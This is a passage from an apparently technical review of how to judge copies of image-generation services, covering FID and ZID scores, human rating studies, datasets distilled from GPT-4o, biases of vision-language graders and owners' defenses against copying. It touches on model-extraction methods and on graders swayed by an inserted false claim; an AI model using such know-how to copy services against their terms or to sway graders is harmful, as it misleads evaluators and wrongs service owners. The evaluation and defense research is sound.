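Chen's replacement, ZID, combines six statistics based on similarities between images. It gives a score for the size of the difference between the generated and reference images, a permutation test of whether they differ, and, where the evidence is clear, a sign showing whether the generated images are too alike or too scattered. The noise images had a ZID of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for real photos. The sign could distinguish a surrogate that had lost some of its victim's variety from one that produced strange pictures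 the victim never would, even if both had the same FID. ZID scores are comparable only when the number of images, the features and the reference set are the same, and the test requires repeating the calculation for every random division of the images.

Permutation tests can't replace a measure of distance. Almost every surrogate differs from its victim in some way, so a test with enough images will detect a difference even when the copy is excellent. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski point out that we can't judge quality from a detected difference, and that two models may not be equivalent even if the test finds no difference.

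### Resizing and file formats

Before Inception can process an image, software has to resize it to 299 by 299 pixels. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that widely used FID programs created jagged edges and false patterns when shrinking large images, because they always averaged over the same small area. Good software averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image.

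Two programs that shrink images differently can produce different features from the same image. For example, if an image's columns of pixels alternate between black and white, halving its width by keeping every other column gives a solid black or solid white image, while averaging neighboring columns gives gray.

File compression causes a similar problem. Parmar and colleagues found that GANs trained on JPEG images don't fully reproduce the small distortions from JPEG compression. Saving the generated images as JPEGs can therefore improve FID considerably without any change to the model.

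This can easily happen when testing a copy of a service. If the service returns JPEGs and the tester saves the surrogate's images in a lossless format, the agreement FID also reflects the difference between file formats. Saving both sets in the same way removes that difference, although compressing the surrogate's images once may not exactly reproduce the service's own processing. Parmar and colleagues' program, clean-fid, standardizes the resizing. Both precautions take little effort, but scores from clean-fid aren't comparable with those from older programs.

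### Scores without a reference point

The FIDs of Mi and colleagues' Van Gogh victim (109.78) and surrogate (110.00) differ by only 0.22, but the two scores alone can't establish that the surrogate copied the victim's ability almost perfectly.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Mi and colleagues give no uncertainty for their FIDs. Szyller and colleagues trained their Monet surrogate five times, and its FID from real paintings had a standard deviation of 1.21. In Mi and colleagues' own experiments, giving the earlier method twice as many queries worsened its score by 8.24 points. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of that was chance, but would take extra computing time.

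Like the Monet scores, these also lack a starting point, the FID of the untouched photos. With it, a tester could calculate how much of the victim's improvement the surrogate achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{FID}(P,R)-\text{FID}(A,R)}{\text{FID}(P,R)-\text{FID}(V,R)}$$

$P$ is the set of untouched photos, $R$ the real paintings, and $A$ and $V$ the surrogate's and victim's pictures. If the photos had an FID of 200, the surrogate achieved 99.8% of the victim's improvement. If they had an FID of 110.5, the victim improved them by only 0.72 points and the surrogate by 0.50, a share of 69%. The share is only a rough guide, since equal differences in FID don't always represent equal changes in the pictures, but it takes just one more FID calculation, with no queries or training.

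At the other end of the scale, two sets of real Van Gogh paintings would also have an FID above 0. If that score were 100 for sets of the size used here, both models would be close to the best possible result, whereas a score of 30 would mean that both were equally poor imitators. Some research on GANs commonly reports such a score. *Demystifying MMD GANs* lists an FID of 2.49 for real bedroom photos beside 31.95 for its best bedroom generator, which shows readers how much the generator could still improve. The calculation takes little compute, but both comparisons must use the same number of images, and a painter's surviving work may not provide enough.

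Agreement scores need a different reference point, such as the victim retrained on the same data with another random seed. Mi and colleagues' Van Gogh surrogate had an FID of 59.09 from its victim. If a retrained victim had an FID of 20 from the original, the surrogate would be a much less faithful copy than an ordinary retraining. If the retrained victim's FID was instead 80, the surrogate must have learned something particular to the original victim. Jagielski and colleagues made a related comparison for classifiers by training surrogates repeatedly on the same victim-labeled data, but none of the style-transfer studies includes a retrained victim.

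As with the copied bedroom generator, comparing the copy with a model trained only on public data would show what the victim's outputs had added. The "earlier method" in Mi and colleagues' tables can't be that baseline, because it was also trained on the victim's outputs. Comparing the copy with it shows only which method uses those outputs better.

Both of these comparisons require training another model, which is feasible for researchers who trained the victim themselves on public data. Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial cartoon filter. A tester can still send some photos twice to see whether the filter's outputs vary, and can score the untouched photos against the filter's cartoons as a baseline.

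## Do people rate the copy as highly as the original?

Szyller and colleagues asked 125 people to rate pictures from their Monet and anime models, and concluded that people judge the surrogate models to be about as good as the victim models. As far as they knew, this was the first user study of a copied model. The ratings support their conclusion, but less firmly than the published statistics suggest.

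### The ratings

For each task, participants saw 20 photos in random order, each next to a stylized version. The victim model generated ten of these versions and the surrogate generated the other ten. Participants gave a 5 if the version looked very similar to a Monet painting of the scene, or to an anime character matching the selfie, and a 1 if it had no resemblance. Each model received 1,250 ratings per task.

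| Task | Victim's average | Surrogate's average | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo to Monet | 3.20 | 2.91 | 0.29 | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ |
| Selfie to anime | 3.11 | 3.08 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models' true averages were the same. It comes from Welch's t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of its random error:

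$$t = \frac{M_V - M_A}{\sqrt{s_V^2/n_V + s_A^2/n_A}}$$

Here $M_V$ and $M_A$ are the average ratings of the victim and the surrogate, and $s^2$ and $n$ are the variance and number of each model's ratings. Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's test allows the two sets of ratings to have different variances.

By this test, people rated the Monet surrogate lower than its victim, and the gap is far too large to be chance variation between ratings. The anime result is harder to interpret. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a high p-value can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one.

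### Testing for equivalence

No test can show that two averages are exactly equal, but a researcher can choose a bound $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and test whether the true difference lies within it. The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One tests whether the data rule out a true difference of $-\Delta$ or lower, and the other whether they rule out $+\Delta$ or higher:

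$$t_L = \frac{(M_V - M_A) + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{(M_V - M_A) - \Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

SE is the standard error from Welch's test. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

A difference can be statistically significant and still count as equivalent. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.2 points and the bound is 0.3, the data show a difference smaller than the bound. Large studies often produce this result because they can detect very small differences.

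Szyller and colleagues set their bound at a Cohen's d of 0.3. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, pooled across both models. They converted this bound into about 0.49 points for Monet and 0.50 for anime. From the data, they could rule out differences larger than 0.38 points for Monet and 0.11 for anime, so both results appeared to fall well within the bound.

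The conversion seems to be wrong. The paper gives standard deviations of 1.59 and 1.76 for the Monet ratings and 1.76 and 1.50 for the anime ratings, but these numbers match the other published results only if they are variances, the squares of standard deviations. The last two columns below were recalculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Result | Published | If they are standard deviations | If they are variances |
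|---|---|---|---|
| Monet: p-value for the difference | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | $2.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| Monet: smallest bound that passes | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Anime: smallest bound that passes | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Monet: d = 0.3 in rating points | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Anime: d = 0.3 in rating points | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Rounding of the averages can explain the small remaining gap in the first row. Reading the values as variances is also more plausible because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of only 1.41. A standard deviation of 1.76 would mean that most people chose 1 or 5.

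On the variance reading, the Monet surrogate passes by only about 0.01 points (0.38 against a limit of 0.39). The anime surrogate still passes easily.

A loss of 0.39 points, equivalent to 39 out of every 100 ratings dropping by one point, might well matter to a company selling Monet filters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the bound in advance, and Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to justify it. Szyller and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.3. Drug researchers have a standard bound, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between two drugs' averages to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

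Like the FIDs for these models, the ratings also lack reference points, because participants didn't rate any real Monets or untouched photos.

### Why ten pictures per model are too few

Welch's test treats the 1,250 ratings as independent, but each participant rated ten pictures from each model. A generous rater raises both averages without changing the difference between them. The test treats that generosity as random error, which probably makes it less likely than it should be to detect a real difference. Lakens gives a separate formula that corrects for this when the same people rate both models.

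The small number of pictures causes an error in the other direction. All 125 people saw the same ten landscapes from the surrogate, so if one happened to be unusually ugly, adding more raters wouldn't dilute its effect. The published test can show how people rate these 20 pictures, but not how they would rate the models' pictures in general.

If the average ratings of a single model's pictures had a standard deviation of half a point, then with ten pictures per model the standard error of the difference would be at least $0.5\sqrt{2/10}\approx 0.22$ points, over four times the value in the published test. The 90% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7 for Monet and from about −0.4 to 0.4 for anime. Neither difference would be statistically significant, and neither surrogate would pass the equivalence test. The actual variation between pictures can't be calculated from the published averages.

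A mixed model can account for both problems. This statistical method can treat the participants and the test items as samples from larger populations, as *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains for experiments on reasoning. It works best with many participants and many items. For reaction-time experiments, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 people and 40 items. The Monet study came close to that total, but with 125 people and ten items.

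Participants rated how well each picture achieved the style, which is a measure of task quality. They never compared the victim's and the surrogate's versions of the same photo, so the study contains no evidence about agreement between the two models.

### When FID and people rank the copies differently

By FID, the Monet surrogate is a better copy than the anime surrogate, since it is closer to its victim and loses less task quality. People's ratings put the two in the opposite order, with the anime surrogate losing 0.03 points and the Monet surrogate losing 0.29. Szyller and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needs scores that better reflect human perception.

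That may be true, but two tasks can't establish it. They can be ranked in only two ways, so two unrelated measures would disagree half the time. The choice of pictures could also have produced the reversal. The two rating gaps differ by 0.26 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.32 if pictures vary as much as in the example above.

The comparison also assumes that a point of FID means the same for paintings as for anime faces. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Across six image collections, how much FID changed as pictures improved depended on how densely packed and how varied the reference images were. Within each task, the victim has the better average on both FID and the ratings, so the two don't conflict.

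A third possibility is that both measures are right. FID gets worse when a model's pictures have too little variety, but someone looking at one portrait at a time can't see the lack of variety. People would rate an anime surrogate highly despite its poor FID if it drew convincing but fairly similar faces.

### How well automatic scores match human opinion

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study that provides better evidence about FID. More than 1,000 people looked at individual images, some real and some from one of 41 generators, and judged whether each was real. Their 207,000 answers were used to calculate how often each generator fooled people. FID didn't correlate strongly with this rate, except on a collection of tiny, simple images. Diffusion models often fooled people more than GANs did but had worse FIDs, and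 differences in variety didn't explain the mismatch. Replacing FID's Inception network with DINOv2 largely removed the mismatch.

This matters when the surrogate and victim are different types of model. If someone copies a diffusion model with a GAN, FID may rate the surrogate more favorably, relative to its victim, than people do. This effect can't explain the Monet and anime reversal, because all four models were GANs.

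Scores based on a newer network don't always match human opinion either. *GICDM* (2026) tests other image-quality scores against the same human data. Scores based on Inception features showed almost no significant correlation with human opinion, and even scores based on DINOv2 features showed none for face photos.

*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) reports a much better result for a variant of FID, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.70 with people's preferences. The test used 116 groups of photos with different kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and GAN errors, and about 1.13 million human judgments. But some kinds of damage are far worse than others, so the groups are easier to rank than two models of similar quality.

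FID can fail to measure image quality among the best generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that real photos held back from a training set had an FID of 1.68 against that set. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the real photos, although their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. They also tuned generators to match real photos in the features of newer networks, which often made the pictures look better but the FID worse.

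Two studies tested scores on style transfer itself. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (Deng, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) collected 34,608 votes on 864 pictures, made by 12 methods in 12 styles. People compared two pictures at a time and chose the better one for style, for preserving the photo's content, and overall. In *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three raters scored 878 pictures from 1 to 10, mainly for style. The table gives rank correlations, with each score oriented so that a higher value means a closer match.

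| Score | Compares the picture with | Deng and colleagues | Lokesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram loss (texture statistics) | style example | 0.04 (style) | 0.05 |
| CLIP similarity | style example | 0.20 (style) | 0.18 |
| LPIPS | original photo | 0.59 (content) | −0.39 |
| ArtFID (content distance and a relative of FID) | both | 0.11 (overall) | not tested |

How well LPIPS matches people's ratings depends on what they are asked to rate. A picture that stays close to the photo preserves its content but may have barely changed style. The test itself partly caused the negative correlation, because most of the pictures came from sequences that gradually turn a photo into a painting. The three raters were members of the research team, and each picture was scored by only one of them.

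Neither study tests how well FID ranks whole models. Deng and colleagues ranked individual pictures, which is harder than ranking models by their average quality. Their results suggest how people may have interpreted the Monet question, which asked about both the style and the input scene. When a voter thought one picture had the better style and the other preserved the content better, the overall vote went to the one with the better style 80.3% of the time. High ratings may therefore be weak evidence that a surrogate kept the right face.

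Software trained on human opinions does better. Deng and colleagues trained a small network on their votes, and its rankings of methods it hadn't seen had a correlation of 0.67 with people's overall preferences. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a general vision-language model matched human ratings about as well as people matched one another on most criteria, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.70. But it gave overly high scores to images with visible defects, such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. A surrogate might differ from its victim in these defects, so human raters are still necessary.

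### How people could judge agreement

A direct test would show people the victim's anime portrait of a selfie, along with portraits of the same selfie by the surrogate and an independent model, and ask which of the two is closer to the victim's. The independent model could be the victim's design retrained from a different random seed. Because both candidates show the same person, people couldn't choose by an obvious feature such as hair color. If they chose the surrogate's portrait only half the time, the surrogate would be no closer to this victim than an ordinary retraining.

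Some trials should instead offer the surrogate's portraits of two similar-looking people, only one of whom appears in the victim model's portrait. A surrogate that paired portraits with the wrong selfies would fail this test, even if its FID were perfect.

Task quality needs a separate question: which of the two models' versions of the same photo looks more like a Monet? Deng and colleagues prefer forced choices to ratings because people use rating scales differently. Keeping the photo the same also helps. When they asked new people to repeat some of the comparisons, agreement on style was 0.55 for two versions of one photo in one style, but 0.39 when the photos or styles differed. (On this scale, called Cohen's kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

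The researchers could decide beforehand to call the models equivalent if the surrogate's true share of the votes is between 45% and 55%. By Lakens's sample-size formula, about 860 independent votes would give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the two models are equally good. With a new photo for each vote, the victim's pictures would cost about $14 at the price Szyller and colleagues used, or $77 at the highest price Mi and colleagues found. The original 125 participants could have covered 2,500 photos if each had judged a different set of 20.

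Votes don't show how large a difference is. A surrogate whose pictures were always slightly blurrier could lose every comparison and still be an excellent copy. So people could also rate how close each of the surrogate's pictures is to the victim's, with the retrained victim's pictures as a reference point.

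## How are text-to-image and image-editing services imitated, and how are the results judged?

The best-known image services now accept a written prompt, or a picture with an instruction such as "make the sky stormy". The steps for imitating one are the same as for copying a cartoon filter. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending such services, describes an attack that uses prompts instead of photos.

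The imitation is harder to judge than a copied filter because the service can return a different picture each time it gets the same prompt. The imitating model also usually starts as an open model that could already generate pictures, so any particular good picture may have little to do with what it learned from the service.

### Imitation as a source of training data

Most researchers who imitate these services collect a commercial model's pictures, publish them as a data set, and fine-tune open models on them. They call the service a teacher and the new model a student, and don't describe the work as an attack.

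*Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), calls this a "rapidly dominant paradigm" for making training data. Researchers first prepare prompts, often with a language model, and send them to the service. In some projects, a vision-language model then rewrites the instructions to fit what the service returned. According to the survey, most of the industry reports it covers describe using proprietary models in this way. The developers of the open model Z-Image refuse to, because they expect models trained on other models' outputs to accumulate errors and grow more alike.

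One such data set, Pico-Banana-400K, contains about 386,000 examples made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It cost about $100,000 in fees, or 26 cents per example.

### Three collections of GPT-4o's pictures

Three data sets from 2025 use the image generator of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI sells to developers as gpt-image-1.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, collected 45,000 prompt-image pairs and 46,000 edits. For some prompts, they sampled attributes such as objects, a background and a style, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned them into a description. For others, Gemini described real-world pictures. They write that GPT-4o generated all the images, but also that they paired the descriptions of real-world pictures with the original pictures, so some of the 45,000 images may not come from GPT-4o. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters,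 in six hours on eight graphics cards and named the result Janus-4o.

In *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from three public collections of image edits. They kept most of the source pictures and instructions but had gpt-image-1 redo the edits, producing more than 1.5 million examples. The new edits sometimes did not follow the instructions exactly, so for about 10% of the instructions in one collection, they had GPT-4o write a new instruction describing what had actually changed.

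Rewriting instructions to match the service's outputs improves the student's task quality but reduces its agreement with the service. Suppose the service responds to "make it autumn" by adding snow, and the researchers relabel the example "make it winter". The student learns to do what the user asks, whereas a faithful copy would add snow when asked for autumn.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) made 80,000 examples for *OpenGPT-4o-Image*, about half of them edits, covering 51 kinds of task. These include some that earlier collections had neglected, such as scientific illustrations, text inside pictures, and several edits at once. To produce prompts in bulk, they filled sentence templates with words from lists of objects, actions and settings.

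All three teams present their data as a contribution to open research and disclose where the pictures came from. Wang, Li and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google's Gemini, Midjourney and Stability AI prohibit customers from using outputs to develop competing services or train competing models. Wu and colleagues add that such terms may limit redistribution of the data. None of the papers settles the legal question of how these terms apply to an academic data set. Once the pictures are public, a company can train on them without querying the service that produced them.

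### Scores before and after

The table compares several open models before and after fine-tuning, with GPT-4o's score for reference. GenEval checks whether images generated from short prompts have the right objects, counts, colors and positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. GEdit covers 11 kinds of edit and is scored out of 10, and ImgEdit covers nine and is scored out of 5.

| Data set | Model | Benchmark | Before | After | GPT-4o |
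|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT-4o-Image | Janus-Pro | GenEval | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M | FLUX Kontext | GEdit | 6.26 | 7.24 | 7.49 |
| | | ImgEdit | 3.52 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| OpenGPT-4o-Image | UniWorld-V1 | GEdit | 4.85 | 5.43 | 7.49 |
| | | ImgEdit | 3.26 | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| | OmniGen2 | GEdit | 5.80 | 6.31 | 7.49 |
| | | ImgEdit | 3.39 | 3.82 | 4.20 |
| | Harmon | GenEval | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

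Every model improved, but the Janus-Pro result is weak. Its score rose from 0.76, which Chen, Cai and colleagues measured themselves, to 0.80 after it was trained into Janus-4o. Chen, Bai and colleagues, however, list Janus-Pro at 0.80 before that training, so the gain is no larger than the difference between two measurements of the starting model. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, Janus-4o improved from 84.12 to 85.71 out of 100, and the two papers report nearly the same starting score.

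Janus-4o also learned to edit pictures, which Janus-Pro couldn't do, and scored 3.26 on ImgEdit. In a test on 52 prompts, judged by only one person, it beat Janus-Pro 27 times and lost 11 times. Chen, Cai and colleagues' results don't include GPT-4o, so its GenEval score in the table comes from Chen, Bai and colleagues.

More data didn't always help. UniWorld-V1 scored 5.50 on GEdit with 20,000 examples, 5.79 with 30,000 and 5.43 with 40,000. Chen, Bai and colleagues report a steady rise only after combining GEdit with ImgEdit.

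They also fine-tuned UniWorld-V1 on ShareGPT-4o-Image. This raised its GEdit score from 4.85 to 5.26, while their own data raised it to 5.43. ShareGPT-4o-Image was thus enough for most of the improvement, and the more careful choice of tasks in their own data added less.

### What the teacher's pictures added

A before-and-after comparison credits the teacher with everything that changed, including the effect of training for longer. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran a better test. They fine-tuned two open models on 100,000 examples at a time, keeping the source pictures and instructions the same and changing only the edited pictures. These are the GEdit scores:

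| Model | Source of examples | With the original edits | With GPT-4o's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium | OmniEdit | 3.92 | 4.91 |
| FLUX.1 dev | OmniEdit | 4.93 | 5.98 |
| SD3-Medium | HQ-Edit | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| FLUX.1 dev | HQ-Edit | 4.34 | 5.67 |

GPT-4o's pictures were clearly better training material than the original edits. The gain was largest for HQ-Edit, whose original edits came from DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model. Also rewriting the instructions had a mixed effect. For FLUX.1 dev trained on OmniEdit, it raised the ImgEdit score from 3.24 to 3.40 but lowered the GEdit score from 5.98 to 5.88.

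Wang, Yang and colleagues' headline score of 7.24 for FLUX Kontext comes partly from a second network they added to read the instructions. Without it, the fine-tuned model scored 7.12, so the data account for 0.86 of the 0.98-point gain.

The averages also hide how little the student learned about editing text inside pictures. GPT-4o scored 8.45 on this task and FLUX Kontext scored 6.10. Fine-tuning on the data alone raised FLUX Kontext's score only to 6.22, and with the added network it fell to 5.45. The final model was also slightly worse than the original at keeping a given character or object recognizable in a new picture. It scored 7.99 on the OmniContext benchmark, compared with 8.20 for the original and 8.95 for GPT-4o.

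Results on Complex-Edit, a benchmark that combines several edits in one instruction, help separate what the student learned from what it could already do:

| Model | Follows the instruction | Preserves everything else | Picture quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Kontext before | 8.56 | 8.39 | 8.51 | 8.49 |
| FLUX Kontext after | 8.99 | 8.41 | 8.93 | 8.78 |
| GPT-4o | 9.29 | 7.51 | 9.47 | 8.76 |

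The student's average score has caught up with that of its teacher, GPT-4o, but its scores moved toward GPT-4o's only in the two columns where GPT-4o was better. An accurate copy would also have learned to change parts of the picture it should leave alone, as GPT-4o often does, but the student still leaves them unchanged.

The GEdit scores for the 11 kinds of edit show something similar. Before training, FLUX Kontext's scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 1.32 points per kind. Fine-tuning on the data alone reduced the difference to 0.81. Adding the second network improved the overall score but increased the difference to 1.12, partly because the student scored 7.75 for changes of motion and GPT-4o scored 5.41. Even this comparison is crude, since two models with identical scores can produce quite different images.

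A student model with abilities of its own can surpass its teacher, although Wu and colleagues write that training on a proprietary model's outputs implies a quality ceiling set by the teacher. Harmon overtook GPT-4o on GenEval, mainly by placing objects correctly and giving each the right color. Some of the gain may come from training on similar prompts, because OpenGPT-4o-Image includes thousands of examples about counting and position.

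A "before" score may also reflect the teacher's influence. Training on commercial services' pictures is so common that an open model may already have learned from some during its original training.

### When one prompt has many right answers

The randomness of the service doesn't ruin its pictures as training data. Janus-4o builds an image from tokens, codes that each stand for a small piece of it. Training minimizes

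$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, S)$$

where $S$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is the next token in the teacher's picture and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt asks for a cat, and the service draws a gray one 70% of the time and an orange one otherwise. The expected loss is lowest when the student gives the two colors probabilities of 70% and 30%. A model trained on squared pixel error would blend them.

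The student can still lose this variety when it draws. To make its pictures follow the prompt more closely, Janus-4o adjusts its scores before choosing each token:

$$l_g = l_u + s\,(l_c - l_u)$$

Here $l_c$ is the token's score (a log-probability, up to a constant) with the prompt, $l_u$ is its score without the prompt, and $s = 5$. If a single token decided the cat's color, and gray and orange were equally likely without the prompt, the adjustment would raise the 7-to-3 odds in favor of gray to the fifth power. The student would then draw a gray cat 98.6% of the time, even though it had learned the teacher's proportions perfectly. One picture per prompt would rarely reveal the difference.

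A tester can't always control a service's randomness. *PaintBench* (2026), a benchmark of precise edits, ran the open models with a fixed random seed but had to use the providers' default sampling for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and two Google models.

This makes paired scores misleading, for the same reason they can favor a blurry enlargement. Suppose the service's pictures for one prompt have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A perfect copy that samples independently has an expected squared difference from the service of $20^2 + 20^2 = 800$. A defective student that always returns a brightness of 100 scores better, with an expected squared difference of 400.

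### What the graders measure

GEdit, ImgEdit and similar benchmarks use vision-language models to grade edits. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) specifies the input to one grader, ImgEdit-Judge. The grader receives the instruction, the original picture and the edited picture, then returns scores from 1 to 5 for content preservation, visual quality and a third criterion. It doesn't receive the teacher's version of the edit, so its scores can only measure task quality.

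The grades can be unstable. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five graders on 1,196 edits. When they asked GPT-5.5 to grade the same edit twice, its ratings on a 10-point scale changed by about a point on average. Averaging over many edits removes most of that noise but not a consistent bias. All five graders gave higher ratings after reading an invented claim that most people liked the edit. When the graders had to choose between two edits, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of one grader's choices, while repeating the question unchanged reversed 10.5%.

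Grading may also be biased when the grader comes from the same company as the teacher. OmniContext, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade both GPT-4o and the student trained on GPT-4o's pictures. One practical reason for choosing an OpenAI grader is that GPT-4o gave the best feedback on average in *MJ-Bench*, a test of graders for text-to-image models.

Most evidence that models favor their own work comes from text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own image captions an average score of 0.80, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* argues that most of the reported self-preference in text grading is an artifact of how researchers measure it.

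For images, the tests have found little favoritism:

- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) tested graders on photos to which image models had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. GPT-4o accepted OpenAI's versions about as often as the average grader did, and Gemini was harsher than average on Google's. The comparison doesn't show how strict each grader was with other companies' pictures, so it can't rule out a small preference.
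- *VIF-Bench* (2026) allows that comparison. GPT-5 gave GPT-Image-1 a lead of 2.65 points over the open model Qwen-Image-2511, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 2.56. If GPT-5 favored its own company's model, the effect was tiny.
- *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The top three models stayed the same, although some lower places changed. Gemini had written the checklists for both rounds.
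- *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) replaced GPT-4V with the open model Qwen3VL-8B and got highly consistent rankings.

None of these tests checks whether an OpenAI grader favors a student trained on OpenAI's pictures. A tester could check this by having graders from several companies score two students trained on the same tasks by different teachers.

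Graders share some errors, so using another company's grader doesn't remove them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared two ways to improve a text-to-image model, one of which had a vision-language model pick the best of 16 pictures. Three graders from two model families accepted many wrong pictures that the picker had chosen, so the gap between the methods was smaller under each grader than under human judges. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that language models rate pictures overall about as well as people do, but are far worse at noticing incorrect anatomy.

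These shared errors matter for student models trained on filtered data. Pico-Banana-400K used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score every edit and kept only those above a threshold. A student trained on the remaining edits may learn to make the mistakes that such graders miss, and its benchmark scores would then be too high no matter which company's model did the grading.

### A test of agreement

To measure agreement with a random service, a tester needs several pictures per prompt from both models. The prompts should be ones that the student hasn't trained on. For each prompt, the tester can calculate

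$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert a - v\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert a - a'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert v - v'\rVert$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the features of two of the student's pictures, and $v$ and $v'$ those of two of the service's. Statisticians call this the energy distance. It has the same form as KID, with distances in place of similarities, and a perfect copy again scores 0 on average. In the brightness example, the student that always returns 100 scores about 9.3, so this measure ranks the two students correctly.

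A single score for all the pictures together would miss pictures drawn for the wrong prompts, just as FID does.

With 20 pictures of the cat, the tester's estimate of the share of gray ones would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise for one prompt, but averaging over 100 unrelated prompts would reduce the error to about 1 point. Comparing a second batch of 20 from the service with the first would show how large $D$ is when both sets come from the same model. Two batches for each of the 100 prompts make 4,000 pictures, which would cost about $1,040 at Pico-Banana-400K's 26 cents per example, roughly 1% of what that data set cost to make.

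The service must also be the version that supplied the training data. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) lists GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5 Flare as well as GPT-Image-1, which made these collections. The versions can differ a lot. In *MDMR-Bench*, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, GPT-Image-2 scored 86.37 and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 75.15.

The tester should also calculate $D$ for the open model before fine-tuning. If the student ends up closer to GPT-4o than it began, it may have learned features specific to GPT-4o's pictures, or it may have become better at following prompts, which would bring it closer to any good image model. Training a second student on Gemini's pictures for the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If both students end up equally close to GPT-4o, the first has improved at generating images in general but has not become a copy of GPT-4o.

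## Can an owner spoil the outputs for copying, or show that a model is a copy?

Terms of service don't stop anyone from saving an image service's pictures and training a model on them. The owner can also alter the pictures so that they make poor training data, or look for evidence that a suspicious model was trained on them. The alterations should keep a copy from matching the original model, but customers shouldn't notice any loss of quality. Evidence of copying has to distinguish copies from models trained independently.

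### Altering latent codes and finished pictures

Hu and Pang tested six alterations on their PGGAN face generator. They accept that, apart from limiting queries, an owner can do little to stop a surrogate from matching the pictures the service returns. Their defenses therefore aim to make the surrogate worse at generating realistic faces, by making the returned pictures less representative of real ones.

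Two of the defenses replace the customer's latent codes. In linear interpolation, the service picks two codes and generates pictures from nine points on the line between them, so one face gradually turns into another. In semantic interpolation, it moves a code in a direction that changes one visible trait, such as age or hairstyle. To find that direction, Hu and Pang scored many generated faces for the trait and fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. The direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

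The other four alter the finished picture. One adds random noise, one adds noise calculated to make a recognition network label every face a goldfish, one blurs the picture slightly, and one compresses it as a JPEG. All six alterations worsened the surrogate's FID. Random noise and semantic interpolation remained effective as the number of queries grew, while the others became less effective.

Hu and Pang give two reasons why altered codes work as a defense. The pictures are more alike, and points between random codes don't follow the distribution that the generator was trained on. With linear interpolation, perhaps only the first reason applies to a PGGAN. A point between two normally distributed codes is closer to zero than a typical code, but its direction is just as random, and PGGAN's standard design uses only the direction. Each picture is therefore as typical as one made from a random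 code, but the customer gets fewer independent pictures per query. That would explain why the defense weakened as the number of queries increased.

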